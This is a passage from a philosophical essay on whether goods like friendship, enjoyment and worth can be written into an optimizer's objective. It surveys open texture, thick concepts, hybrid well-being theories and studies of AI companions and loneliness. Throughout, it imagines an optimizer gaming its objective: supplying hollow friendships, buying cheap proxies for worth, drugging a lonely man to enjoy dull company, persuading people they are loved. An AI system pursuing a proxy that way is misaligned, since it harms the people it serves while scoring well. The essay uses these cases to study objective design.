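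Open texture differs from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but Shapiro and Roberts point out that we could agree to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. Nobody can say exactly how many chats at a bus stop turn an acquaintance into a friend, but the scorer could settle on thirty. Her line would be arbitrary, but she would know where she needed one. With open texture, she can't draw the lines in advance because she doesn't know which questions will come up. A scorer in 1950, for example, would hardly have thought to add a clause about copies.

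Waismann called open texture "something like possibility of vagueness". Ben-Yami criticises this description and objects that Waismann seems to think only definitions can draw boundaries. The second objection seems right, since parents teach children what a dog is mostly by pointing at dogs. But a boundary drawn with examples can also leave new cases undecided.

Waismann made an exception for mathematics. As Ogleznev (2022) explains in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, a rule generates the natural numbers one after another, so it is never unclear whether something is a natural number. Waismann's example was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, which is hard to verify because nobody can check every number, not because the word "prime" is unclear. Checkmate seems to be closed in the same way,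 since the rules of chess determine whether any position is checkmate.

Many philosophers make another exception for natural kinds such as gold. Waismann imagined a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new sort of radiation. Today a chemist could find out whether it was gold by finding its atomic number. If friendship had a hidden structure like gold's, psychologists might discover it and use it to determine whether the copies were friendships. This seems unlikely, because how people classify things depends on what they want to do with them. In Shapiro and Roberts's example, cooks group tomatoes with lettuce and biologists group them with oranges. Even if all human friends had the same process in their brains, somebody would still have to decide whether a companion without a brain could be a friend.

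Ordinary speakers can mostly ignore open texture, because they don't need rules for cases like Waismann's cat that grows to a gigantic size. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used more ordinary cases. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly bans cars, but it is less clear whether it bans bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart described a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases". Zeifert argues that Hart and Waismann were describing the same thing in different degrees.

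An optimizer can make debatable cases common. If debatable friends are easier to supply than clear-cut ones and the objective counts them, it will supply mostly debatable friends. A judge can also wait until a case comes up before deciding whether roller skates count as a vehicle in the park, but the scorer has to write her objective in advance.

### Words that praise as well as describe

The second reason to expect trouble concerns evaluation. If someone calls an act bad, you learn that they disapprove of it but very little about what happened. If they call it selfish, you also learn that somebody put themselves first. Philosophers call concepts like good, bad and right "thin", and concepts like selfish, kind and cruel "thick". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces the label "thick" to Bernard Williams, who used it in 1985 for concepts that combine evaluation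 with description.

Description and evaluation may be hard to separate. On the simplest theory that separates them, to call a remark tactful is to say that it has some neutral feature and is good because of it. John McDowell argued in 1981 that there may be no such feature. He was arguing against R. M. Hare and J. L. Mackie, who thought that people who make value judgements notice a neutral feature of the world and take an attitude to it.

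McDowell's argument starts from a principle most philosophers accept, that two things can't differ in value unless they also differ in some other way. If one remark was tactful and another tactless, something else also differed, such as the words or who was in the room. In mathematical terms, tact is a function of the neutral facts, because fixing all of them settles whether a remark was tactful.

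But a function need not have a formula. The principle guarantees a neutral difference between any tactful remark and any tactless one, but the tactful remarks may have no neutral feature in common. Even if you described a thousand of them in neutral terms, there might be no way, in those terms, to separate them from the tactless ones.

An anthropologist might not share, even in imagination, the concerns of the people who talk about tact. If tactful remarks had a neutral feature in common, she could learn to spot it and use the word as they do. Without one, she could study every remark they have ever called tactful and still not know whether to call the next one tactful. McDowell saw no good reason to assume that she could learn to use the word.

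Debbie Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, gives examples that make this plausible. You can be tactful by slipping out of a conversation unnoticed or by staying and drawing attention to yourself. Interrupting someone is normally impolite, but it can be tactful if they are about to make an embarrassing mistake. Kirchin (2017), in *Thick Evaluation*, describes a child who badly wants some chocolate. Refusing to share it with her might be cruel, but it might be kind if her teeth are at risk. If someone has just hurt her feelings, sharing may be kinder. Each new fact can reverse the verdict, and it isn't obvious that there is any limit to such facts. Kirchin calls this outrunning, because the concept seems to go beyond any neutral description of the cases.

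Friendship offers similar examples. A friend who turns up uninvited is welcome the day after your mother dies, and less welcome on your honeymoon.

According to Roberts, two acts that are alike in themselves could differ in tact because of something outside them. If so, only the neutral facts about the entire world are certain to determine whether an act is tactful, and a scorer would find it hard to put all of those into a formula.

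### The exact claim

McDowell's suggestion is now known as the shapelessness thesis. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, distinguishes two versions of it.

The weaker version holds that the meaning of an evaluative word doesn't include a neutral description of the things the word applies to. The stronger version is about the word's extension, the set of all actual and possible things to which it correctly applies. It holds that these things share no real similarity that anyone could state in non-evaluative terms and understand without relying on the evaluative word, whether or not the similarity was supposed to be part of the word's meaning.

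The weaker version can be true even if the stronger version, which implies that there is no formula to find, is false. Water is an example. People understood the word for thousands of years without having heard of hydrogen, so the formula H₂O was no part of what they meant, yet all water is H₂O. If friendship is like water, a scorer would not find its formula by thinking about what "friendship" means, but she might find it through research.

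### Is there a pattern to find?

Roberts mainly asks what someone must believe if they think a thick concept can't be split into a neutral part and a thin evaluation. She concludes that they must accept shapelessness in the stronger sense. On this view, what tactful remarks have in common is just that they are tactful, and you have to evaluate a remark to find out whether it is. She grants that there is no conclusive argument that evaluative concepts are shapeless, but adds that there is none against it either. She mentions friendship as a concept whose analysis would change dramatically if this view were correct.

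Kirchin agrees that thick concepts can't be split, but he thinks the argument from outrunning is weaker than its supporters believe. If there were only 20,005 ways for an act to be kind, someone could list them all. The argument therefore works only if the number of ways is infinite, and the only evidence for that is a few stories like the one about chocolate. Those stories mainly persuade people who already doubt that a neutral description is possible. Kirchin concludes only that evaluative concepts could be shapeless, and that we will probably never know for certain whether they are.

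Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that there has to be a pattern. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), they describe someone who changes her moral judgement in response to neutral information. She judges an act wrong when she learns that it broke a promise, right when she learns that breaking the promise saved a life, and wrong again when she learns that many more lives were lost as a result.

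They argue from how people learn to do this. A child hears people call a limited number of acts right, and soon she can apply the word to new acts. If the right acts had no neutral feature in common, however complicated, her examples would not guide her in new cases. She does manage new cases, so the examples must contain a pattern.

McDowell's defenders can reply that the child picks up an evaluative pattern, because her parents teach her to care about certain things as well as to use a word. This seems true of most children. But a child learns what her parents care about from what they do and say, and a physical brain must turn those sights and sounds into a verdict. It would be surprising if no neutral description fitted what the brain was doing. Even so, that would only describe how people judge, and they may all judge some cases wrongly, whereas the stronger version of shapelessness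 is about which acts really are right or kind.

People may be able to learn a pattern that nobody can write down. Most English speakers can hear that "a red big ball" is wrong without being able to state the rule. So even if Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, the scorer may have no definition. A machine might learn the pattern from examples, but it would not be working from a definition.

### Filling in the letters

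Hurka and Daniel Elstein have tried to analyse thick concepts in a way that still explains why McDowell's anthropologist would fail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they suggest that calling a distribution "just" means saying that it is good and that it has some properties, as a distribution, that make any distribution with them good. The meaning of the word doesn't specify which properties these are. The anthropologist can therefore know that justice concerns distributions without knowing which ones are just, because that requires a view about what makes a distribution good.

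One could analyse friendship in a similar way. A relationship is a friendship if it is good and has some properties X, Y and Z that make any relationship with them good. These properties concern how two people treat and feel about each other. This analysis may well be correct, but the scorer can't use it until someone specifies the properties. Kirchin complains that Elstein and Hurka "sneakily only put in three letters", and he suspects that the full list would be very long.

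Still, the analysis leaves more room for a neutral definition of friendship than shapelessness does. X, Y and Z could be neutral properties, which philosophers might identify by arguing about what makes relationships good. But Roberts shows that an analysis of this general kind could also allow that the good-making properties have no neutral pattern from case to case. So a scorer can't infer that friendship has a neutral definition merely because someone has split it into a description and an evaluation.

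### Horses are hard to define too

Väyrynen doubts that shapelessness has much to do with value. He found no direct argument for the stronger version in the literature, and points out that McDowell claimed only to be removing a prejudice against it. Its supporters rely mostly on outrunning, which Väyrynen thinks has a more ordinary explanation. Philosophers have trouble defining even "horse" or "red" without using the word itself. The same seems true of "painful", and of some of biologists' terms for the structures of organisms. If we can't say what all cruel acts have in common without mentioning cruelty, it may be for the same sort of reason, whether or not "cruel" is evaluative.

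Väyrynen also argues that many evaluative words have a neutral pattern once the context is fixed. What counts as a good philosopher varies from one conversation to another. But a hiring committee that decided clarity and originality matter more than rigour and carefulness could sort new candidates fairly reliably. "Selfish" may be simpler still. If the context fixes how much more good a person must pass up for others before she counts as selfish, everyone who exceeds that amount shares a neutral feature.

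The scorer could try the same approach by asking what would make someone a good friend for this lonely man, this year. She might decide that he needs a patient person who lives nearby and likes trains. That would be a sensible brief for a human matchmaker, but it depends on the man's circumstances, which an optimizer can change. After a year of attentive company, he may need someone who will disagree with him.

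Väyrynen's comparison should make defining friendship seem less mysterious but no easier. People who can't define "horse" still buy and sell horses without much trouble, because the buyer and the dealer both know roughly what a horse is for. But a supplier who wanted only to deliver as many horses as possible for the money might send elderly Shetland ponies that don't suit the buyer's purpose.

### Are the three goods thick?

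So far the examples have mostly been words like "tactful" and "cruel", and it isn't clear that friendship, knowledge and play belong with them. Roberts includes friendship in her list of ethical concepts, and Kirchin says that "knowledgeable" seems to bring in evaluation, but play is harder to classify.

One test, adapted from a suggestion of Väyrynen's, is whether you can use the word while doubting that the thing it names is good in any way. "She knows how many grains are in her hand, and it's worth nothing" sounds coherent. So does "They were playing, and it was a complete waste of an afternoon." "He is a true friend to her, and there is nothing good about it" sounds much odder. By this test, friendship is the best candidate for a thick concept, while knowledge and play look more like neutral concepts that people happen to value.

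However, most of the conditions for these goods seem to involve judgments about value. Friends care about each other's good, so judging whether Ruth cares about the lonely man requires some idea of what would be good for him. If she brings him whisky whenever he asks for it, she may be caring for him badly or only keeping him quiet. Many philosophers require knowledge to rest on good grounds, and "good" is one of the thinnest evaluative concepts. Finnis's later account of play mentions excellence. Suits's definition of a game comes closest to being neutral, because you can check whether a player has accepted an inefficient means without deciding whether the game is worth playing, but it therefore includes many games that are not worth playing.

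Neutral definitions may usually include hollow cases. "True belief" is neutral, or nearly so, but it includes the sleuth's lucky guess. "Enjoyed for its own sake" is fairly neutral, but it includes the game that nobody can lose. When philosophers add conditions to exclude such cases, they tend to use words like "good", "important" and "excellent". Whether the word "play" is thick therefore matters less than it first seems, because the scorer is trying to define play that is worth having, which is an evaluative idea even if play is not.

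### What "genuine" adds

List theorists often try to exclude hollow cases by adding an adjective, as Hooker does with "important knowledge" and "significant achievement". A scorer might likewise specify "genuine friendship".

An adjective like "genuine" sometimes draws a real boundary. A laboratory can test whether genuine leather came from an animal's skin without knowing why anyone prefers it to plastic. There is no such test for "genuine friendship", so the phrase implies a boundary without specifying where it is. Similarly, adding "significant" to "achievement" doesn't help a scorer who is already trying to leave out trivial achievements.

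Adjectives like "genuine" help someone who already understands the good they describe. If you tell a sensible adult that your nephew needs some genuine friends, they won't suggest chatbots, because they understand friendship well enough to fill in what you left out. The adjective gives very little help to a system that has only the words.

Other conditions are more useful. A scorer can check whether two people "would still ring each other if nobody paid them", and this condition excludes the actors who visited the lonely man for 20 each. Requiring both parties to have minds excludes mindless chatbots, if the scorer can find out which ones are mindless. Philosophers have proposed many such conditions, and each excludes some hollow cases. A definition made of them can be incomplete and still be much better than a count of companions.

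### What follows for a written objective

If the stronger version of shapelessness is true of friendships worth having, no neutral description picks out exactly those friendships from all possible relationships. Any objective that a scorer writes in neutral terms will then include some hollow cases or leave out some valuable ones, however many clauses she adds. These mistakes may still be rare, and the hollow cases may be hard to produce. If the remaining hollow cases all took more resources to produce than real friendships, an optimizer would have no reason to supply them. People may also still be able to recognise a friendship. The scorer could write "friendships worth having" and ask someone with good judgement to assess each case, but then she would be relying on the judge and not on a definition.

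One could also deliberately define friendship too narrowly. If the definition leaves out some valuable friendships, people miss a few chances, but if it includes one hollow case that is easy to produce, they may get nothing else. The definition could therefore count only pairs of people who have met every week for ten years without payment and have visited each other in hospital. Nearly all such people today are friends. But an optimizer might find it easier to put people in hospital than to make them fond of each other, and so could meet the definition without producing friendship.

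Whether a better narrow definition could succeed depends partly on whether shapelessness implies holism, the view that a feature which makes an act tactful in one case may make it tactless in another. Roberts thinks it does, which would mean that some further fact might always spoil a neutral description that had worked until then. Väyrynen denies the implication. Aristotle thought that moral generalisations hold only "for the most part", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*. Such generalisations are good enough for a person choosing friends, who has no reason to look for the exceptions.

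If the stronger version is false, some neutral description fits all the friendships worth having. The scorer may never find it, since it need not be part of what anyone means by "friendship" and could be too long to write down. Even if she finds it, open texture would still be a problem, because the words in her description, such as "person" and "cares", will have unsettled cases too. Väyrynen notes that the notion of a shape doesn't apply where a word's extension is indeterminate. So her description could be right about every settled case without settling how many friends the man has among the thousand copies.

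This failure is different. If friendship is shapeless, a definition can miss the right answer, but with the copies there may be no right answer until people decide on one. People can put off that decision, argue about it, or invent a new word, but a program that adds up friendships has to produce a number. It will count 1,000 if it counts every being that remembers the man and cares about him, and 1 if it stores friends by name and the copies share a name. A programmer who chose between those methods years earlier, perhaps to save memory, would have decided how many friends the man has without considering the question.

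## Does it help to require that people enjoy a good as well as have it?

A scorer who can't define genuine friendship could still ask the lonely man whether he enjoys the friendships he has. His answers would at least stop an optimizer from scheduling him time with worthy people he can't stand. Several philosophers agree that a good must appeal to someone to benefit them, but they add that it must also be worth having. Theories that combine these two conditions are the best-known hybrid theories of well-being.

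Derek Parfit sketched a theory with this requirement in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He described hedonists who ask whether knowledge or an awareness of beauty would be good for someone who neither enjoyed it nor wanted it to continue. They answer no, and conclude that all the value is in the enjoyment. Woodard, in *Hybrid Theories*, quotes Parfit's diagnosis that these hedonists treat the value of a whole as the sum of the values of its parts. Knowledge you don't enjoy might be worth nothing, and so might pleasure in something trivial, even if enjoying knowledge is worth a great deal.

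Later philosophers disagreed about which attitude a person needs. In *Well-being as enjoying the good*, Kagan (2009) explored the view that you are well off only if your life contains objective goods and you take pleasure in them. Robert Adams similarly identified well-being with "enjoyment of the excellent". Joseph Raz held that well-being consists mainly in succeeding at worthwhile goals, and that a goal somebody else achieves for you doesn't count. Richard Kraut wrote in 1994 that you must love something worth loving and be related to it in the right way. Susan Wolf said that meaning, which she considers one part of a good life, arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness".

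Kraut imagines a man who spends his winters knocking down as many icicles as he can before they melt. Kraut thinks the man gains nothing by succeeding, however much he wants to do it. Adams imagines a woman who swims the English Channel. She is cold and anxious for most of the swim, but Adams counts her as enjoying it if she savours the achievement.

| | Worthwhile | Not worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
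| **Enjoyed** | A woman swims the Channel and savours having done it | A man in Nozick's experience machine is thrilled with the novel he thinks he is writing |
| **Not enjoyed** | A chemist makes important discoveries that bore her | A man knocks down thousands of icicles and gets no pleasure from it |

Hybrid theorists can easily explain why the swimmer benefits and the icicle man doesn't, but they disagree about the chemist and the man in the machine.

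### The man in the machine

Nozick's man is as delighted as any real novelist, but he has written nothing. In *The Disjunctive Hybrid Theory of Prudential Value*, Van Weelden (2017) cites Jennifer Hawkins's observation that we could draw at least two lessons from such cases. Events outside our minds may affect our well-being whether or not we know about them, or the benefit may come from knowing about them.

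Suppose a novelist dies believing that every publisher threw his manuscript away, when in fact a small press had printed it and readers loved it. The book's success made his life better if outside events count by themselves, but not if only what he knew counts.

Kraut later rejected both lessons. According to Theunissen, Kraut's more recent view is that only the quality of our experience matters to how our lives go. On this view, whether your friends actually care for you makes no difference, so the deceived businessman was as well off as the man whose family loved him.

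Philosophers who think the machine leaves something out can say that pleasure in writing a novel is worth having only if there is a novel. But if the pleasure is worth nothing without one, a blissful lifetime in the machine is no better for the man than a tedious lifetime in it. That seems too harsh, since almost anyone would choose the blissful lifetime for a relative who could never leave the machine.

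### Two ways to combine enjoyment and worth

Woodard calls the harsh version the joint necessity model. On this model, neither enjoyment nor worth counts for anything without the other. He thinks hybrid theorists need only the weaker claim that how much one contributes depends on how much there is of the other. He illustrates this with a toy theory, which he doesn't defend. In it, you still benefit a little from enjoying something worthless or from having something worthwhile that you don't enjoy, but enjoyment and worth each contribute more when there is more of the other.

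Let E be the amount of enjoyment someone gets from a thing and W the amount of worth it has. These are the simplest formulas for the options:

Separate goods: E + W

Joint necessity: E × W

Amplification: E + W + k × E × W

The number k sets how strongly enjoyment and worth amplify each other. Suppose the man in the machine has 8 units of enjoyment and no worth, the chemist has 8 of worth and no enjoyment, and the swimmer has 4 of each. If we add enjoyment and worth, all three score 8. If we multiply them, the swimmer scores 16 and the others score 0. With k = 1, the amplification formula gives the swimmer 24 and the others 8 each, which seems closest to what most people would say.

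A theorist can also treat enjoying a good and having it unequally. *Reviving Hedonism* (Fanciullo 2020) describes an "objective hedonism" on which only enjoyable experiences benefit us, but they benefit us more if we are enjoying something worthwhile. On this view, the man in the machine gains something, while the chemist gains nothing from her discoveries.

### What an optimizer would buy

Suppose an optimizer has a budget of 10 and can buy fractions of a unit. Enjoyment costs 10 per unit and worth costs 100. If the optimizer maximises the sum of the two, it will buy one unit of enjoyment and no worth, because 10 would buy only a tenth of a unit of worth.

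If it maximises the product and spends x on enjoyment, it has 10 − x left for worth:

E × W = (x / 10) × ((10 − x) / 100)

The product is zero if the optimizer puts its whole budget into either enjoyment or worth. It is highest when x is 5, which yields 0.5 units of enjoyment and 0.05 units of worth, for a product of 0.025. Half of the budget goes to worth even though a unit of worth takes ten times as much of the budget as a unit of enjoyment, and the share would still be half if it took a thousand times as much. So multiplying does much more than adding to protect a good that takes a lot of the budget to produce.

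Amplification gives less protection. With this budget, the optimizer will buy only enjoyment unless k is greater than 9. With a budget of 100, it will buy some worth if k is above 0.9. If we write Fanciullo's objective hedonism as E × (1 + W), an optimizer with a budget of 10 again buys only enjoyment. The theories that rate the life of the man in the machine more highly are therefore riskier objectives when resources are short.

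Multiplying enjoyment by worth also has awkward results. Woodard discusses Chris Heathwood's example of thanking a friend with a concert ticket. She would be ecstatic to hear Madonna and would only mildly enjoy Miles Davis, but suppose his music is much more worth enjoying. If Madonna gets 10 for enjoyment and 1 for worth, and Davis gets 2 and 8, Davis scores 16 and Madonna only 10. Yet she would surely have a better evening at the Madonna concert.

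Woodard replies that only some hybrid theories have this result. For example, if we square the enjoyment before multiplying, Madonna wins by 100 to 32. But an optimizer using that formula would spend two-thirds of its budget on enjoyment instead of half, so adjusting the formula to suit concertgoers also changes what people get in the rest of their lives.

So far the optimizer has been buying real worth, but if worth is as hard to define as friendship, the scorer will have to use a proxy, such as the number of thoughtful questions a companion asks. Suppose a unit of the proxy costs 10 and has no worth. The optimizer spends 5 on enjoyment and 5 on the proxy, and scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, ten times what it could get by buying real worth. The true product of enjoyment and worth is zero. The man also gets half as much enjoyment as he would from an optimizer that maximized only enjoyment, because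 half the budget went to the proxy.

### Can a good benefit someone who dislikes it?

Hooker thinks joint necessity is wrong about both enjoyment and worth. He imagines that Ajay, who already has some success in worthwhile pursuits, discovers a drink he can savour every night before bed. The drink surely makes Ajay slightly better off, although he isn't pursuing anything by drinking it.

Raz had anticipated the objection. He thought the sight of a pretty rose could improve the life of someone who loves flowers, but not the life of someone with no interest in them. The second person's pleasure, in his view, has no bearing on their life as a whole. Hooker accepts that the rose means more to the flower lover, but he thinks the other person gains something too. Hooker seems right, since a pleasure can be good for you without being part of a plan.

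Kagan suggests that sensory pleasures may always have a worthwhile object, because someone who savours a drink is enjoying the goodness of his own body. If so, Ajay is no exception to the rule that we benefit only from enjoying good things. Woodard points out that Kagan's suggestion would not cover the pleasure someone might take in counting grains of sand.

In another of Hooker's examples, a woman spends years resenting a relationship she didn't choose, then finally sees that it is one of the most significant things in her life. Hooker thinks it was benefiting her all along, and would have been even if she had never realised. Her distress was a loss, but it didn't cancel the benefit.

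Kagan distinguishes between how well someone's life is going and how well off she is. He could say that the relationship improved the woman's life before she enjoyed it, but made her better off only once she did. Hooker would probably answer that his own claim was about well-being, and it is hard to see how either could convince the other.

William Lauinger (2013) offers a more conciliatory defence of hybrid theories in *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being*. He argues that nearly everyone has a lasting desire for friendship, accomplishment, health and the other basic goods, even if they rarely notice it. In his example, a man takes the subway to a museum to see beautiful paintings, and on another day flies to the mountains for their beauty. The best explanation of both trips is that he wants to experience beauty.

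People who seem to lack one of these desires may have it but avoid the good because of something unpleasant that comes with it. An extreme introvert may want friends but fear being hurt, or hate having her routine disturbed. Someone with severe depression may want to accomplish something but stay in bed because getting up is painful and seems futile.

On Lauinger's theory, you don't have to want the particular thing that benefits you. A song you have never heard of can be good for you because you want aesthetic experience in general. So he could agree with Hooker that the woman's relationship benefited her, as long as she wanted companionship of some kind. Lauinger was answering an earlier objection by David Brink, and Hooker's essay came out two years later. For the very few people who really don't want a basic good, Lauinger denies that we have sufficient reason to think it is part of their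 well-being.

His answer works only for theories that require desire. The woman may have wanted companionship, but she didn't enjoy the relationship, so his answer doesn't help Kagan, who requires enjoyment. It would also give the scorer a condition that excludes hardly anything. If nearly everyone wants friendship, the scorer can assume that the lonely man does too, but she still has to find out whether his chatbots provide it.

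Fletcher avoids the need for a separate enjoyment condition. Many people reject list theories because of Peter Railton's complaint that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that it might leave him completely cold. Fletcher replies that everything on his list already involves a favourable attitude. You can't have a friend you feel nothing for, or achieve something without aiming at it. A list of social roles and kinds of work would be open to Railton's complaint, because people can occupy a role they loathe.

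Critics may still want more than this. Woodard says that someone could be happy, for instance, without valuing happiness. But Fletcher's approach does help the scorer, since an optimizer can't supply friendship as he understands it without the affection. It doesn't help her with hollow instances, because they often involve the same attitudes. The lonely man may be very fond of his chatbots, and Rawls's grass-counter is aiming at something.

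### Enjoying a good for what it is

Suppose you are reading poetry that bores you while eating chocolate that you love. You are doing something worthwhile and feeling pleasure, but you aren't enjoying the poetry. Hurka (2019), in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, uses a case like this to show that a hybrid theorist must require pleasure in the good itself. If a scorer multiplied the total enjoyment in an evening by its total worth, an optimizer could get a high score by combining a physics lecture with a box of chocolates. The scorer has to multiply enjoyment by worth separately for each thing the person does.

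Hurka argues that if pleasure in chocolate doesn't make reading poetry any better, pleasure in poetry can't matter just because it is pleasure. He thinks it matters because it fits its object, since poetry is worth enjoying. Whether an attitude fits doesn't depend on how it feels to have it. Compassion, for example, fits another person's suffering although it is painful. He concludes that theories said to combine something subjective with something objective actually combine two objective things. Parfit had said that hedonists saw half of the truth, but Hurka thinks they saw none of it, because they valued pleasure for the way it feels.

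Hurka asks us to imagine that Picasso painted, and Tiger Woods plays golf, only for money. Both men have plenty of other pleasures, but take none in the activity itself. Hurka thinks their lives are still considerably better than if they had earned the same money counting blades of grass. He also considers Aristotle, who may have enjoyed what he wrongly believed was knowledge of the laws of motion. This pleasure fitted its supposed object, since knowledge of physics would be worth enjoying, and Hurka thinks it was significantly good too. If Hurka is right about these cases, it is harder to believe that having a good and enjoying it are each worthless alone.

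A hybrid theorist could insist that the best wholes contain attitudes that are both fitting and pleasant. Hurka doesn't see why pleasure at a success should add this extra value if an equally fitting pain at a failure doesn't. He allows that some hybrid theory may be true, but suspects that the value of enjoying a good may be only the value of the good plus the value of the fitting attitude. An optimizer that accepted this would go back to producing whichever of the two was easier to produce. If Aristotle's mistaken pleasure was significantly good, then so, it seems, is the pleasure Nozick's man takes in his nonexistent novel, and a machine could supply a great deal of that pleasure.

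Wall and Sobel's *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being* (2025) calls a theory subjective according to the role it gives to "warrantless attitudes", which are attitudes that nothing about their object calls for, such as a liking for peppermint. By this test, a theory that counts only fitting enjoyment doesn't seem to have a subjective part, which supports Hurka's point.

Wall and Sobel (2025) also describe what they call hybrid goods, which owe some of their value to warrantless attitudes and some to objective features. Friendship is one of the goods they explore. The lonely man might have two neighbours who are equally kind and funny, and simply get on better with one of them. She is no more worth liking than the other, but she would probably be the better friend for him. A scorer who looked only at the neighbours' merits would have no reason to choose her, so the scorer also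 has to consider what he happens to like, which an optimizer can change.

### Making people enjoy what they get

It may be much easier to make the man enjoy his evenings than to improve them. Enjoyment produced by a drug that makes dull company delightful would count in full towards E. Under joint necessity, the optimizer would still have to provide some real worth, but it could do so by finding the man a neighbour who bores him and giving him the drug.

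Kagan's version of the theory rules out the crudest of these methods. He requires a genuine connection between the pleasure and the good, including the person's belief that what they enjoy is good. Hurka reports that Kagan also thinks the good should cause the pleasure. If the drug would have made the man just as cheerful in an empty room, he isn't enjoying his neighbour's company in Kagan's sense.

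A subtler drug might pass this test by making the man more responsive to other people, so that the neighbour's stories really cause his pleasure. Some drugs like this would be welcome. If an antidepressant lets a man enjoy his old friends again, nobody would call his pleasure fake. The difference seems to be that his friends were worth enjoying all along and his illness had kept him from noticing. To tell the cure from the manipulation, the scorer has to know how much the company is worth, which she hoped to avoid by asking people what they enjoy.

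She might instead let people refuse what the optimizer offers. According to *hybrid wellbeing and the value of freedom*, Serena Olsaretti argues that people are most likely to endorse valuable things if they are free both to attain them and to forgo well-being. A right to refuse would protect the man from company he dislikes, but it would do less to protect him from a chatbot he enjoys, because he has no wish to refuse it.

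Kagan's requirement of belief could make matters worse if the scorer measures worth by a proxy. Imagine two men who get equal pleasure from the same mindless companion. One treats it as a pastime and doesn't think it is his friend. The other is convinced that it loves him. Only the second man believes that he has the good of friendship, so only he enjoys his companion in the way Kagan requires. If the companion also does well on the proxy for worth, the scorer will give full marks to the deluded man and none to the other. The optimizer can then raise the score by persuading both men that they are loved.

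## Do people who use AI companions get what friendship gives?

Both of the men with mindless companions might say they feel less lonely, and they might be right. Researchers have recently tested this in experiments and followed users of AI companions for up to a year. They mostly measure the usual effects of friendship, such as less loneliness, and not whether a user and a companion are friends.

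### How many people use AI companions?

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, reports that XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot, has over 660 million users, Character.AI, where people chat with user-created characters, has 28 million, and Replika has 2.5 million. These totals depend on who counts as a user. Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, write that Replika has reported more than 30 million registered users.

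In spring 2025 Common Sense Media, a non-profit organisation, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17. De Freitas reports that 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% used one daily. About 18% practised social interactions with a companion, and 12% used one for emotional or mental health support. A third had chosen a companion over a person for a serious conversation, and 31% found these conversations at least as satisfying as those with human friends.

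Estimates of how many people use chatbots for company depend on how you ask. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, asked 1,131 American adults on Character.AI for their main reason for using it, and only 11.8% chose companionship. But 51% used terms like "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when they described their relationship with the chatbot in their own words.

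People use general-purpose assistants differently from AI companions. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection.

### Fifteen minutes of company

The best-known evidence in favour of companions is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024). One of its experiments varied the instructions given to a chatbot. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, reports that a deliberately useless chatbot had no effect on loneliness, one instructed to be helpful but not empathetic reduced it slightly, and a friendly, empathetic one reduced it most. One 15-minute conversation reduced participants' loneliness significantly, by about as much as talking to another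 person did.

In another experiment, participants talked to the chatbot every day for a week. Their loneliness score averaged 36.6 before a conversation and fell by an estimated 7.6 points afterwards. On most days they were less lonely after the conversation than a control group that had no chatbot. The conversations relieved their loneliness more than they had expected.

The relief did not build up from one day to the next. De Freitas, who led this research, describes it as short-lived. He attributes it mainly to users feeling heard, which psychologists usually think only other people can provide.

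### A chatbot or a stranger

A friend would be disappointing if you felt better only while talking to her. In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li (2025) tested whether daily conversations have a lasting effect. Li randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to spend two weeks texting a fellow student they didn't know, texting a chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Li's team had instructed Sam to listen actively, show empathy and be a supportive friend. Students in both texting groups exchanged eight to ten messages a day.

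The table combines results from *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* (404 Media) and *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026).

| | Texting the chatbot | Texting a fellow student |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy in the partner's messages | More | Less |
| Negative mood just after texting | Fell | Fell |
| Loneliness after two weeks | Down about 2%, the same as for journaling | Down about 9% |
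| Contact after the study | Very few carried on | A third exchanged contact details |

Sam, the chatbot, sent more empathetic messages than the human partners did, but only the students with a human partner became significantly less lonely. Li thinks this is because the students had little chance to give anything back to Sam, and they did express far less empathy towards it than towards each other. In the University of British Columbia's announcement *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), she says that giving support as well as receiving it "makes us feel we matter".

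There are also more mundane explanations. The paired students had met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, but nobody could meet Sam, the chatbot. A fellow student can also invite you to a study group, which Sam could not do. De Freitas adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations, and forgetting them would have put it at a serious disadvantage. A fairer trial would use pairs who had never met and a chatbot with a good memory.

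### Do companions make people lonelier?

Li's team warned that their trial did not show that chatbots cause harm. Two larger questions remained: what happens over more than two weeks, and whether people who talk to chatbots see less of each other.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that varied how participants interacted with a chatbot and what they discussed. By the end, participants on average were slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with people (both coefficients were −0.02). The trial can't show that the chatbot caused either change, because every participant used one. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could have caused both.

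In the trial, participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and socialised less, even after adjusting for how lonely and social they were at the start. But they chose how long to spend, so the random assignment can't show whether the extra time caused the difference. Someone having a bad month might spend more time with the chatbot because of it.

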